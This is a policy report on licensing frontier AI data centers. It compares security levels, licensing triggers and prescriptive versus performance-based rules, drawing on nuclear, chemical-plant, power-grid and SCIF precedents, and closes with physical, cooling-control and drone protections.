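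Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also links security to capability, as did an earlier version (Google DeepMind, 2025). For models that people could misuse to cause severe harm, the April 2026 version sets a target called "Security Level 2+". The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL3 is meant to stop those attackers, so the target appears to lie between SL2 and SL3.

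Google DeepMind can also accept a lower security level, for example if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every company relied on a clause like this, they could all stay at a low level without breaking their own policies.

Both policies describe plans and targets, and there is little outside evidence about actual security. In the May 2025 FAR.AI talk *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail the SL2 benchmark. The estimate is more than a year old and comes from an advocate of stronger security, so it may not describe the leading companies today. The Foundation for American Innovation found that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of traffic in an AI cluster and that, outside classified work, current data center standards rarely call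 for enough shielding against stray signals. On this evidence, few sites would likely be ready if licenses required SL4 immediately.

### Three possible triggers

A license could set a facility's security level by its computing power, by the capability of the models it holds, or by the harm that would follow if someone stole them.

Computing power is the easiest trigger to measure. A regulator can count chips or read the size of the electricity connection from the building plans, but these show only what the site could do. Measuring a model's capability requires testing it, as developers do under their own policies. The harm from a theft depends on the model's capability and on what the thief would gain that they could not get elsewhere. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has publicly released the weights, however capable the model is.

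Three invented facilities show where each trigger fails.

| Facility | Computing power | Capability | Harm if stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge site serving an old model | Level too high for the weights | Low level | Low level |
| A small site holding a new model | Level too low, or no license at all | High level | High level |
| A building finished before its model is rated | Level known before construction | Level unknown | Level unknown |

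A computing threshold would make the operator of a huge site spend heavily on protecting the secrecy of a model that few people would bother to steal. The site may still need strong protection, because thousands of businesses might depend on its service and its owner could start training a frontier model there next month. NIST's method suits this case because it rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, so the site could be rated low for confidentiality and high for availability.

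Licensing by size fails most seriously at small sites. A few terabytes of weights fit on a handful of servers, and a thief who copies them there gets the same file as one who breaks into the main campus. A license based on size would need an extra rule that no licensee may send a model to any site, licensed or not, whose security is below the level the model requires. The SL5 Standard applies the same idea within one network, where the most sensitive models stay in isolated enclaves and lower-risk models can run outside them.

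Both triggers that depend on the model are hard to apply to an unfinished building. Google DeepMind does its main capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, when the weights have already been on the training cluster for some time. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An architect cannot use either policy to decide now whether to shield the walls.

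RAND's 2024 report suggests applying protections by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. The default could not be SL5 until facilities can achieve it. A more workable rule would give each new training run the security level of the developer's most capable rated model until tests justify changing it. This rule would sometimes be too strict, and it would be too lax if the new model is far more capable than its predecessor. The regulator could limit that second risk by requiring tests on checkpoints during training.

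Security levels should have two triggers, applied at different times. Planned computing power should determine which protections the builder puts into the walls, power supply and chips, because it is the only possible trigger known early enough. Expected harm should then determine which models the operator may load, with capability tests as the main evidence. Some owners would pay for shielding they never need, but adding it later to a working cluster would cost more.

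Under the developers' policies and the SL5 draft, each company decides how sensitive its own models are. Because the company also pays for the security, it has a reason to rate them low. A licensing agency should be able to overrule the company's rating.

### Compliance and resistance to attack

A security level may measure the wrong thing. An assessor awards it by comparing a site with a list of measures, and the list covers only attacks that its writers thought of. An operator could therefore follow its policy perfectly and still lose the model weights to an attack the policy didn't cover. RAND accepts part of this argument, since it assumes that capable states have methods its experts have never seen.

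*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides on a RAND project, reports that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". It describes a custom design with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. Such a building has fewer ways in, so its security depends less on identifying them all.

RAND defined each level by the attacker a site must stop, and meeting the benchmark is only evidence that the site has reached that level. A site that lacks most SL3 measures will probably fail to stop a criminal gang, but having all of them does not show that it would succeed. An inspector can still use the benchmark to turn away weak sites.

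The benchmarks also include real attacks. At SL3, the operator hires an elite outside team, gives it access to designs and code, and has it try to break in. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to extract model weights, both by hand and with automated tools. A good team's failure to break in is direct evidence that the facility can resist attack, and a license could make the facility's security level depend on that result.

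This reply works well for SL3 but poorly for SL5, because no test team can imitate an OC5 operation and an SL5 rating would therefore rest largely on argument. RAND also described its 2024 benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a regulator who copied them straight into a license would be using them for a purpose they were not designed for.

### What a facility license cannot protect

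Even a site that fully met its security rating would protect only what stays inside it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts and identified 44 attack methods for their July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, meaning training methods and other know-how. Six are specific to insights, including drawing a researcher into conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The experts considered several of the 44 feasible even for amateurs.

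These secrets are worth stealing because better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model is useful as it is, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, in addition to the levels for weights. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so a license that required only "level 4" would be ambiguous. The main protection is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal lists of who may know what. At ISL4, the company separates the compartments with encryption, restricts foreign travel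 and reviews what staff publish. ISL5 forbids remote work on the most sensitive insights and includes living quarters on site.

A facility license could cover the training code stored on the cluster and the people who enter the building, but it would not cover a researcher's home, a conference dinner or an office in another city where the staff never touch the machines. Many of the ISL4 and ISL5 measures restrict employees wherever they are, so the duty to apply them would have to fall on the developer as an employer. A separate RAND report on ways to enforce AI security describes one such system, in which the government sets and enforces standards for the developers of high-risk models. Under that system, a company could not avoid the duty by moving its researchers out of the licensed building.

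## Prescribed measures or required results

A regulator can use a license condition to specify what an operator must install, what it must achieve or how it must manage a risk. This choice is separate from the choice of security level, since a regulator could write SL4 in any of the three ways. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish the forms by the stage of a company's work that each targets.

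- A rule that names the measure targets what the company does. It might require a certain kind of lock.
- A rule that names the result targets the outcome. It might require a door to hold for ten minutes against someone with power tools, and leave the design to the company.
- A rule that requires a managed process targets planning. The company has to identify its hazards, choose precautions, check that they work and correct them when they don't.

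American meat plants work under a managed-process rule. Each plant identifies the points in production where it can control contamination, sets a limit for each, and records whether it stays within those limits.

The distinction between requiring a result and prescribing a measure is not sharp. The Mercatus Center, a research group, cites a court that saw little difference between requiring that drivers can see in the dark and requiring that cars have lights.

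### One duty in three forms

Take the duty to stop anyone from copying a model's weights in bulk. A regulator could draft it in these ways:

| Form | Draft text | What an inspector can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named measure | Keep stored weights on devices that hold nothing else, with a hardware limit on outgoing data on every link. | Whether the devices and limiters are in place, and how they are set | A thief copies the weights from the memory of a running server |
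| Required result | A test team with an ordinary employee's access must fail to remove 1 percent of a dummy weight file in 60 days. | Whether the team got the data out | A real attacker has more time or skill than the team |
| Managed process | List every route by which weights could leave, protect each one under an approved plan, test yearly and fix faults within 30 days. | Whether the list matches the site and the operator follows its plan | Nobody at the company thinks of a route |

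A required result has to be something an inspector can observe. "Nobody shall steal the weights" would not work, because the regulator could enforce it only after a theft was discovered. *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* classifies rules aimed at the ultimate problem as general duties or liability, and uses "performance-based" only for rules aimed at a specific contributor to that problem.

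Suppose a contractor connects a new maintenance line to the servers. The named measure doesn't cover the line, because it does not connect to the storage devices. The required result covers it in principle, but the operator may not learn of the problem until the next test. Under the managed process, the operator should have listed the line before the contractor connected it, so an inspector who finds an unlisted line has proof that the operator broke the rule.

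### Named duties on the electricity grid

The cybersecurity rules for North America's power grid mostly prescribe measures. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards under federal oversight. They rank grid systems by importance and set requirements for each level. For the more important systems, for example, a utility must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and cut off a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. Regional bodies audit compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

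Duties like these leave dated records, so an auditor can check compliance by reading them. But utilities can start to focus on producing the records rather than on security. A utility that checks for patches on day 36 has broken the rule even if no patches were available, while one that checks on time and then files a plan to postpone a difficult fix may have complied. Congress's auditors warned in 2011 that utilities were concentrating on compliance instead of comprehensive security.

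In January 2026 NERC gave insiders the highest threat rating in its assessment of the grid, according to the American Security Project. Long experience with rules that prescribe specific duties has therefore not removed the insider threat, which also worries AI developers. The rating does not show that the rules failed, since nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without them.

### The chemical-plant program

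From 2007 to 2023, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program took a different approach, described in GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, mainly based on the amount and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held. It sorted these facilities into four tiers and expected more of those in higher tiers.

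Each high-risk site had to meet 18 performance standards on subjects such as the perimeter, access control, personnel and cybersecurity. The owner chose how to meet them and described those measures in a site security plan. CISA inspected every two years to see whether the site was following its approved plan, and could order corrections.

Despite the name "performance standards", this was closer to a managed process. Inspectors checked each site against its own plan, and nobody staged a mock theft of the chemicals. The inspectors still found faults, including unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks, neither of which would have shown up in a written plan.

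The program ended for reasons unrelated to its design. Its legal authority needed periodic renewal, and the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. But Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). When the authority expired on July 28, 2023, CISA could no longer inspect sites or make them carry out their plans, according to its *CFATS Announcement*.

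Industry groups wanted the program back, and 3E, a company that tracks chemical rules, reported on an attempt to revive it through a defense bill. The program had not returned by September 2026. CISA offers voluntary help instead, and GAO counted 52 active staff supporting chemical security in fiscal 2025, down from 214 a year earlier.

Nobody knows how much security the country lost, because CISA has not assessed the effects and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. A licensing law for AI sites should therefore have no automatic expiry date and should require the agency to preserve its inspection records so that someone can later judge whether the rules worked.

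### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Nuclear plants provide the best-documented test of whether security achieves a required result. Federal law requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's security at least every three years with "force-on-force" exercises that simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how these inspections ran in 2025. Inspectors first walked the site, studied the guards' positions and played out attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at likely weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attack force, using electronic gear that simulates gunfire and explosives, tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. One set of guards fought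 the mock attackers while another kept protecting the plant.

The exercises began in 1991, and the interval between them was once eight years, according to ANS's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, or 47 percent, even though owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has criticized the agency for decades. Many of the plants where the attackers won would presumably have passed a check of their fences and alarms.

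In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 18 sites, including one fuel plant. Guards failed in two and had a marginal result in one. There have been between zero and two failures a year since 2018. Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 percent of plants a year, which is consistent with 2025 but not with 2020 or 2024, when there were no failures.

A site that fails an exercise has to correct the weakness promptly, but the NRC has given every failure since 2018 its lowest grade, "very low" significance. A license that relied on test results would need firmer consequences, such as a ban on loading new models until the site passes a retest.

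The exercises also test only how guards handle an armed assault, whereas cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025. An AI regulator would need a digital version of the exercise, and the nuclear results would be of limited use in predicting how AI sites would do.

The number of exercises, who runs them and what the attackers may do also matter. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) explains that NRC staff wanted two exercises per inspection because a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack, but the commissioners chose one. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the agency will stop running exercises and will observe one that the plant conducts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). King's paper also describes a scoring method that industry is developing to limit how many of the attacker's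 capabilities a scenario may combine.

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the wider overhaul as a way to judge a plant's overall security with about half the resources. Lyman thinks a plant that runs its own test can tilt it in the guards' favor, and he calls the change legally dubious. The law requires the commission to mitigate conflicts of interest, but only as far as it finds necessary. The critics have the better case on the merits, because a plant that designs its own test has an obvious reason to make it easy. The regulator should choose both the test team and the scenario at AI sites.

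### The arguments for each form

The case for prescribing measures is that violations are easy to prove, and a regulator can punish only violations it can prove. The regulator and the licensee will seldom disagree about whether a limiter is missing or an alarm test was skipped. Enforcement therefore costs little, and a builder knows in advance what will pass.

The objection to prescribing measures is that lists go out of date. Attackers and equipment keep changing, but an operator that has installed everything on an old list has still met its duty. This can last for years. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing nuclear requirements, some dating from 2009, that its chairman said reflected past threats and technologies. But the objection applies more to some measures than to others. Requirements for a sturdy wall or a weekly alarm test age slowly, whereas a required firmware setting may be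 obsolete after one generation of chips.

Supporters of required results reason as follows:

1. An operator knows its own site better than a regulator does.
2. If the rule fixes only the result, the operator can use that knowledge to find cheaper or newer protections.
3. The regulator can tell whether the operator has achieved the result.
4. A required result therefore gives at least as much protection for less money.

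The first two steps are plausible. The NRC's June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Only part of the savings would come from dropping named measures, because the proposal also changes drug testing and other matters.

The third step fails for covert theft. A reactor accident is obvious, but a year without visible incidents looks the same whether an AI site is secure or a foreign state has robbed it. Chinese state hackers kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, according to a CISA finding that the American Security Project cites. They were preparing for disruption, but hackers trying to steal could be just as patient.

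Coglianese and Lazer accept that a regulator can measure a proxy that closely tracks the real outcome. A mock theft is such a proxy, but a few tests are weak evidence about any one site. A site where attackers would win one exercise in five would still pass a single exercise 80 percent of the time and three in a row about half the time. At one exercise every three years, those three would take most of a decade. Digital tests can run far more often, which helps against ordinary attackers but not against an OC5 operation, because no test team can imitate one.

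Coglianese and Lazer recommend a managed process for industries where results are hard to measure and companies' technology varies or keeps changing. Frontier AI sites fit that description. But it is difficult to get a company to carry out an expensive plan. Suppose separating a storage network costs $50 million and saves the company $10 million in expected losses. The company gains by ignoring its own plan unless the expected penalty exceeds $40 million. If inspectors catch one such violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $400 million. Few regulators can impose fines of that size, but the threat of losing its license could have a similar effect on the company.

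### A fixed minimum with a tested result

Nuclear law combines all three forms. The eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the current federal text, sets a result by requiring that the plant be able to detect, assess, intercept and neutralize the design basis threat at all times. It also prescribes measures, including that the control room must resist bullets, vital equipment must sit behind at least two physical barriers, and guards must test intrusion alarms at least every seven days. The managed process consists of the plant's own approved security plans and a review of every part of the security program, at least every 24 months, by people independent of it.

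This combination suits AI sites because the fixed minimum covers faults that an occasional test may miss, and the test reveals attacks that the minimum doesn't cover. The operator pays for both, and may also have to pay for a prescribed measure that adds nothing at its site. For example, the NRC now proposes to drop the mandatory clear zone along a nuclear plant's perimeter fence because some sites can detect intruders without one.

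The proposal also shows why the definition of the required result matters. Plants must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core. Under the proposal, they could instead aim to keep any release of radiation below set dose limits, which the NRC says would accommodate reactors without a conventional core. Lyman objects that saboteurs could then cause a meltdown as severe as Three Mile Island's without the agency counting it as radiological sabotage. An AI rule would have the same weakness if it counted only the removal of a complete weight file as a failure, since a thief might find most of a model useful. The nuclear proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalized under the same executive order.

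### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause lets an operator replace a prescribed measure with another that protects at least as well. Under the nuclear version in the eCFR, the plant must submit a technical analysis showing that the substitute meets this standard and the overall security objective. The commission must approve the substitute before the plant uses it. If a measure breaks down, a separate provision requires the plant to supply equivalent protection within a set time.

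A clause that lets a facility replace a listed measure with an equivalent one keeps the list from blocking better designs, but it works only if someone can compare the two measures. Two doors are easy to compare, because a tester can time how long each takes to break. It is much harder to compare a rule that two employees must approve every transfer of weights with software that watches for suspicious transfers. The software may catch more mistakes and still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

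Case-by-case approval also takes work. Some owners of spent nuclear fuel have had to request exemptions or alternatives because rules written for reactors fit their storage sites poorly, and the NRC proposes to replace these requests with a rule suited to the sites. An AI regulator should likewise write a rule when several operators ask for the same substitution. It should also make approvals lapse when the operator changes the equipment around the substitute, since the original analysis may no longer hold.

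### Which form suits which protection

The choice depends on how quickly the protection dates and whether anyone can test it.

| Protection | Best form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, doors and shielding | Named measure, with an equivalence clause | The builder needs the answer before construction, and the measures age slowly |
| Alarms, logs and backup power | Named measure with a test interval | A fault is easy to prove, and automated indicators like FedRAMP's could report it at once |
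| Guards' response to an assault | Required result | A mock attack tests people, barriers and plans together |
| Barriers to copying weights | Fixed minimum plus a required result | A dummy file allows frequent tests, but no test team matches a state |
| Chips and firmware | Fixed minimum plus a managed process | A hidden implant may pass every test, and the equipment changes with each generation |
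| Insider risk | Named checks before access, then a managed process | A background check is easy to verify, but trustworthiness changes over time |
| Software updates | Managed process with deadlines | No fixed list can name next month's flaw |

The last row needs a limit on how long an operator may postpone a fix, or it will repeat the grid's problem with patches. An operator could still ask for more time if an update would interrupt a training run, but it should have to isolate the affected machines until it installs the fix.

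## Buildings, perimeters and access control

The physical protection of a frontier compute facility extends from the property line to the locked server racks. The US government already has detailed building rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms and buildings it accredits for its most sensitive intelligence. The rules even cover the spacing of screws in the walls. A regulator could borrow much of that text, but most SCIFs are offices, and a hall of AI servers needs far more air, water, power and repair work.

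### From the boundary to the rack

The first protection at a well-run commercial site is distance. A bomb's blast weakens quickly as it spreads, so designers keep public roads and parking away from the buildings, leaving a gap called standoff. Posts, ditches and heavy gates stop a vehicle from crossing it at speed. *Data Center Security Principles*, a voluntary guide from the Security Industry Association (SIA), recommends involving security staff before anyone buys land or signs a lease. One reason to do so is that an owner who buys a cramped plot can't add standoff later.

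A fit person can climb or cut an ordinary fence in well under a minute, so the fence is mainly there to hold sensors and mark a line for the cameras to cover. At the gatehouse, a guard checks a technician's name against the day's work orders and searches the van.

People enter the building through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once, which keeps a second person from slipping in behind the first. Many sites also require a badge plus a code or fingerprint. For SCIFs with automated entry, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) limits wrongful admissions to one unauthorized person in 10,000 and wrongful refusals to one authorized person in 1,000. If 500 workers each pass through such a door four times a day, the second limit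 allows two wrongful refusals daily.

In a building with several tenants, steel mesh cages separate one customer's racks from another's. A cage has to reach the structural floor and ceiling, or someone can crawl under the raised floor. Each rack has a lock, and better locks record who opened the rack and when. A technician sent to fix a failed server should have a badge that opens only that server's rack.

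SIA's guide supports all of this in general terms. It lists 12 principles, including overlapping layers of defense and the minimum necessary access for each person, but it doesn't specify wall strengths or response times and leaves each owner to decide how much security is enough. It also recommends keeping the customer's experience "as seamless as possible" within the security requirements, which suits a company renting space to many tenants.

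### Delay and response time

Barriers only help if those still in the attacker's way at the first alarm hold for longer than the guards take to arrive. Delay before the alarm does not count, because the guards are not yet responding.

At a hypothetical site, intruders need one minute to cross the yard, two to force the outer door, five to break through the wall of the server hall and two to open a rack.

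| What raises the first alarm | Time left before intruders reach a server | Guards arrive in 5 minutes | Guards arrive in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor on the fence | 10 minutes | 5 minutes early | 5 minutes late |
| The outer door opening | 7 minutes | 2 minutes early | 8 minutes late |
| A motion sensor inside the hall | 2 minutes | 3 minutes late | 13 minutes late |

Guards who arrive a little late may still catch a thief leaving with stolen drives, but they are too late to stop a saboteur, who only has to reach the equipment.

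SCIF rules give guards 15 minutes to respond if staff lock all material in approved safes (closed storage), and five minutes if material stays out in the room (open storage). Staff cannot lock a running cluster in a safe, so a server hall is effectively open storage and five minutes is the natural limit.

However, the government official who accredits a SCIF may also allow a 15-minute response time for open storage if the site has "security in depth", an extra layer of protection outside the room. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify, and most AI campuses would have one. The same exception lets the builder use the lightest of three suggested walls, three layers of plasterboard on studs, without the metal mesh or plywood that open storage otherwise needs. An intruder with a power saw would get through it in far less than 15 minutes. An AI license should allow the 15-minute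 response only if a timed test shows that the barriers would hold for 15 minutes after the first alarm.

A license should also allow guards to enter the server hall at once. At a SCIF, guards protect the room as their written agreement permits until someone cleared for the material comes to inspect the inside. That person can take up to 60 minutes to arrive, and a saboteur could do a lot of damage to a server hall in that time.

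### How the government accredits a SCIF

SCIFs come under Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705. The technical specifications and a shorter parent standard, ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, set out the process:

1. An accrediting official from the responsible agency sponsors the project, and must approve the design before construction starts.
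2. A site security manager assesses the risks and writes a construction security plan, which covers who may work on the site, how guards check them and who may see the drawings. The official approves the plan before anyone awards a building contract.
3. The builder makes a continuous enclosure. Walls, floor and ceiling join solidly, and any break-in must leave visible marks. Vents and ducts larger than 96 square inches need steel bars or grilles, unless they are less than six inches across in one direction.
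4. The builder adds sound and signal protection. Outside a normal discussion room, a listener may hear loud speech faintly but must not be able to understand it. A specialist decides what shielding against stray signals the room needs.
5. Installers fit alarms with 24 hours of backup power, and staff test them twice a year. A motion sensor must react to someone walking four steps in at least three of every four trials.
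6. The accrediting official or a delegate inspects the finished room and accredits it.
7. Inspectors return at least every five years, and the site's security officer inspects it annually. If conditions become unsatisfactory, the official can suspend or revoke the accreditation, and staff must then move the material to another SCIF.

*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) puts the typical time for SCIF accreditation at 12 to 18 months. Five years between inspections is too long for an AI site, which may replace much of its equipment in that time. A license should require reinspection whenever the operator cuts an opening in the enclosure or installs a new generation of racks.

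The signal protection in step 4 is called TEMPEST. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves, and some signals also travel along power cables and metal pipes. A spy with a good receiver nearby may be able to work out what the equipment is processing. Countermeasures include metal foil or panels in the walls, filters on power lines and non-conducting sections in pipes.

The accrediting official can accept a different measure if it protects at least as well, much like an equivalence clause in a license. This flexibility makes approval less predictable. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, reports that officials and site managers apply the requirements inconsistently from project to project.

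Older SCIFs could originally operate under the standards in force when they were last accredited. In January 2025, a memorandum required all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026). Stolley and colleagues describe the 2025 changes differently, as an overhaul of ICD 705 that makes radio shielding part of the walls, ceilings and doors and will force many existing SCIFs to rebuild. The government withdrew the related requirement for compliance plans on May 4, 2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which still expects security requirements to get stricter. If an AI license only required a building to "meet ICD 705", the builder wouldn't know which version applied, so the license should name a version and set a deadline for existing buildings to meet any new one.

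### What the SL5 Standard changes

The draft SL5 Standard keeps the SCIF construction rules but gives the government's role to the company. Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is a hardened area built to ICD 705 standards, and every machine with network access to protected information must be inside one. A Black Zone may be in the same building but has no network path to that information. The rule covers offices as well as server halls, so a researcher in San Francisco who connects to the protected network must work in a Red Zone.

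How much of ICD 705 applies depends on the threat. An operator worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys would need a different subset of its requirements than an operator that also fears sabotage or theft of training methods.

| Feature | Ordinary commercial site | SCIF | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Normal building walls, often with mesh cages inside | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling; few windows | The same, with no windows unless safety codes require them |
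| Entry | Badge plus code or fingerprint, often an entry chamber | A person who recognizes each entrant, or two automated checks | Entry chambers with sensors against tailgating at every entrance |
| Stray signals | Seldom addressed | Shielding as a specialist directs | Shielded zones, plus shielded racks for the most sensitive models |
| Cables leaving the area | Ordinary conduit | Protected conduit if the data is unencrypted | Hardened, alarmed conduit for traffic from the most sensitive systems, even if encrypted |
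| Wireless devices | Common | Only with approval | None |
| Who approves the site | The owner, sometimes with outside auditors | A government official | The operator's security chief or site security manager |

The SL5 draft is stricter than SCIF rules in most rows of the table but much weaker in the last. In a SCIF project, the site security manager does the work and the accrediting official checks it. The manager must report any departure from the construction plan to the official within three business days. Under the SL5 draft, the site security manager may also accredit the site, and would then report problems to themselves. Even if a separate security chief accredits the site, that person works for the company, which loses money when a building opens late. This may be the best a voluntary standard can do, since no agency is responsible for accrediting AI buildings. A licensing law could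 create that responsibility, and the regulator should then act as the accrediting official.

### A server hall as a SCIF

Size alone doesn't rule out using SCIF rules for a server hall, but what has to pass through the walls makes them difficult to apply. SCIFs range from shipping containers to entire buildings, and some house hardware assembly, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*.

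An air-cooled hall needs openings many times larger than 96 square inches. Bars stop a person from climbing through and let air pass, but they don't block most radio signals. Honeycomb panels can block most radio signals while letting air through their narrow metal cells, but they slow the air, so the fans have to work harder. Liquid cooling replaces the largest ducts with pipes, but metal pipes can carry signals and may need grounding or non-conducting sections.

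The recommendations on power are harder to reconcile. SCIF specifications recommend bringing electricity in at a single point, which leaves fewer places for signals to escape or intruders to enter. SIA's guide recommends several independent feeds so that one failure doesn't stop the site. A training cluster needs several feeds, so the operator would have to filter and guard every entry point.

Shielded racks could be an alternative to shielding a whole hall, but a large cluster would need many of them. The SL5 draft requires shielded racks for systems that process the most sensitive models, and during training that includes nearly every rack of accelerators. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 72 to a rack has about 1,400 racks. Thiergart and colleagues list how much signal each rack must block among their *Open Questions*.

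It is also unclear how much of this shielding is worth having. Reconstructing terabytes of weights from the stray signals of thousands of chips working at once would be extremely difficult. Capturing a short encryption key from one machine is more realistic, and a thief who had also copied the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. Shielding should go first to the machines that hold keys and to the rooms where people work with sensitive material. The rules on sound can apply only to those rooms, because they are meant to prevent speech from being overheard and nobody needs to hold confidential conversations beside the servers.

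The number of people who need to get in is a bigger obstacle than the building. Hardware in a large cluster fails daily, and contractors also maintain pumps, pipes and electrical gear. SCIF rules require cleared staff to escort and watch uncleared visitors at all times, with the ratio of escorts to visitors decided case by case. Under the SL5 draft, only people in the highest vetting tier may enter a Red Zone unescorted or escort others there, and even they must enter with a second authorized person. If 300 contractors worked in the halls during a shift and each escort could watch five of them, the operator would need 60 people from that tier per shift as escorts alone.

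A better layout can reduce that number. Designers can put pumps and electrical equipment in a service corridor outside the enclosure, so that plumbers and electricians seldom enter the hall. On a growing campus, a solid barrier can separate unfinished halls from working ones. ODNI's standard allows builders behind such a barrier to work without specially cleared escorts. But changing the layout of most existing halls would require a long shutdown.

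### Power and cooling controls

Moving the pumps outside the enclosure also moves them away from its strongest protection. Computer control systems, known as operational technology, run the pumps, chillers, switchgear and generators. An attacker who takes over these systems can stop a training run without access to any server. For example, the attacker could get in through a manufacturer's remote maintenance connection, shut the cooling valves and send normal temperature readings to the control room. The servers would overheat within minutes and shut down, or suffer damage if their own protections failed. Triggering the fire suppression system or an emergency power switch could also shut down a hall.

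SCIF rules are little help in protecting building systems because they are meant to protect secrets rather than continuous operation. The specifications require the site to record its lighting, power and environmental controls, their outside connections and the measures that protect them, but don't prescribe those measures. NIST's draft guidance doesn't cover these systems either, although the Foundation for American Innovation considers protecting them more important when the attacker is a state. Thiergart and colleagues list how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones as another open question.

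A license could fill this gap with a few named measures:

- Each hall has safety cutoffs wired directly to their own temperature and pressure sensors, so that no software command can override them.
- Staff can run the pumps and valves by hand, and practice doing so.
- No single control system can shut down every hall.
- Chillers, generators and control cabinets sit behind their own alarmed barrier, even though they hold no secrets.
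- Manufacturers' remote connections stay off until site staff open them for a specific job.

With the first measure, a faulty sensor could shut down a hall unnecessarily, and an intruder could force a shutdown by tampering with the sensor. Using three sensors and shutting the hall down only when at least two are triggered reduces both risks.

### Drones

A small drone can photograph a site, carry a radio receiver to the roof or drop explosives on a chiller. Larger military drones have struck data centers in the Gulf and Russia, but stopping those is a job for the armed forces. The law limits what a private American operator may do to stop small drones.

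A US Justice Department opinion dated November 24, 2026 concluded that detecting drones by sound, camera, infrared or radar generally doesn't violate two federal laws on intercepting communications, according to IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026). Equipment that picks up the radio link between a drone and its pilot raises harder legal questions because it may capture protected communications. The opinion is meant for public authorities, but its reasoning about cameras and radar probably applies to companies too, since those devices don't intercept communications. An operator would still want legal advice before installing radio-monitoring equipment.

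Stopping a drone is much riskier legally. US law generally treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and private radio jamming is also illegal. The November opinion created no general power to disable drones. Law360's *How New Counter-Drone Rule Will Reshape Event Security* describes a new federal counter-drone rule that affects police, airports, stadiums and event organizers. An AI site without special authority would have to call the police and wait, even if the drone could reach the roof in a minute.

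European governments are moving toward giving infrastructure operators a larger role in drone defense. Since August 2026, designated operators in France have been able to seek permission to neutralize drones near protected sites, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). Concern that drones could cut off power to millions of people is driving the wider European debate, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

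Russia relies on penalties. A decree signed in late August lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some Russian data centers have started strengthening the defenses around their outdoor engineering equipment.

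An American license could require the same kind of passive protection, which needs no new legal powers. Steel screens or netting over chillers can stop small drones or set off their explosives farther from the machinery, and spacing the chillers apart limits what one explosion can destroy. Netting would do little against a large military drone. The license could also require drone detection and a written agreement with a police force that has the authority and equipment to respond. If Congress later lets private sites disable drones, the regulator should decide case by case whether to allow it, because a jammer can interfere with other people's radios and a falling drone can injure someone beyond the fence.

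## Network separation and limits on outgoing data

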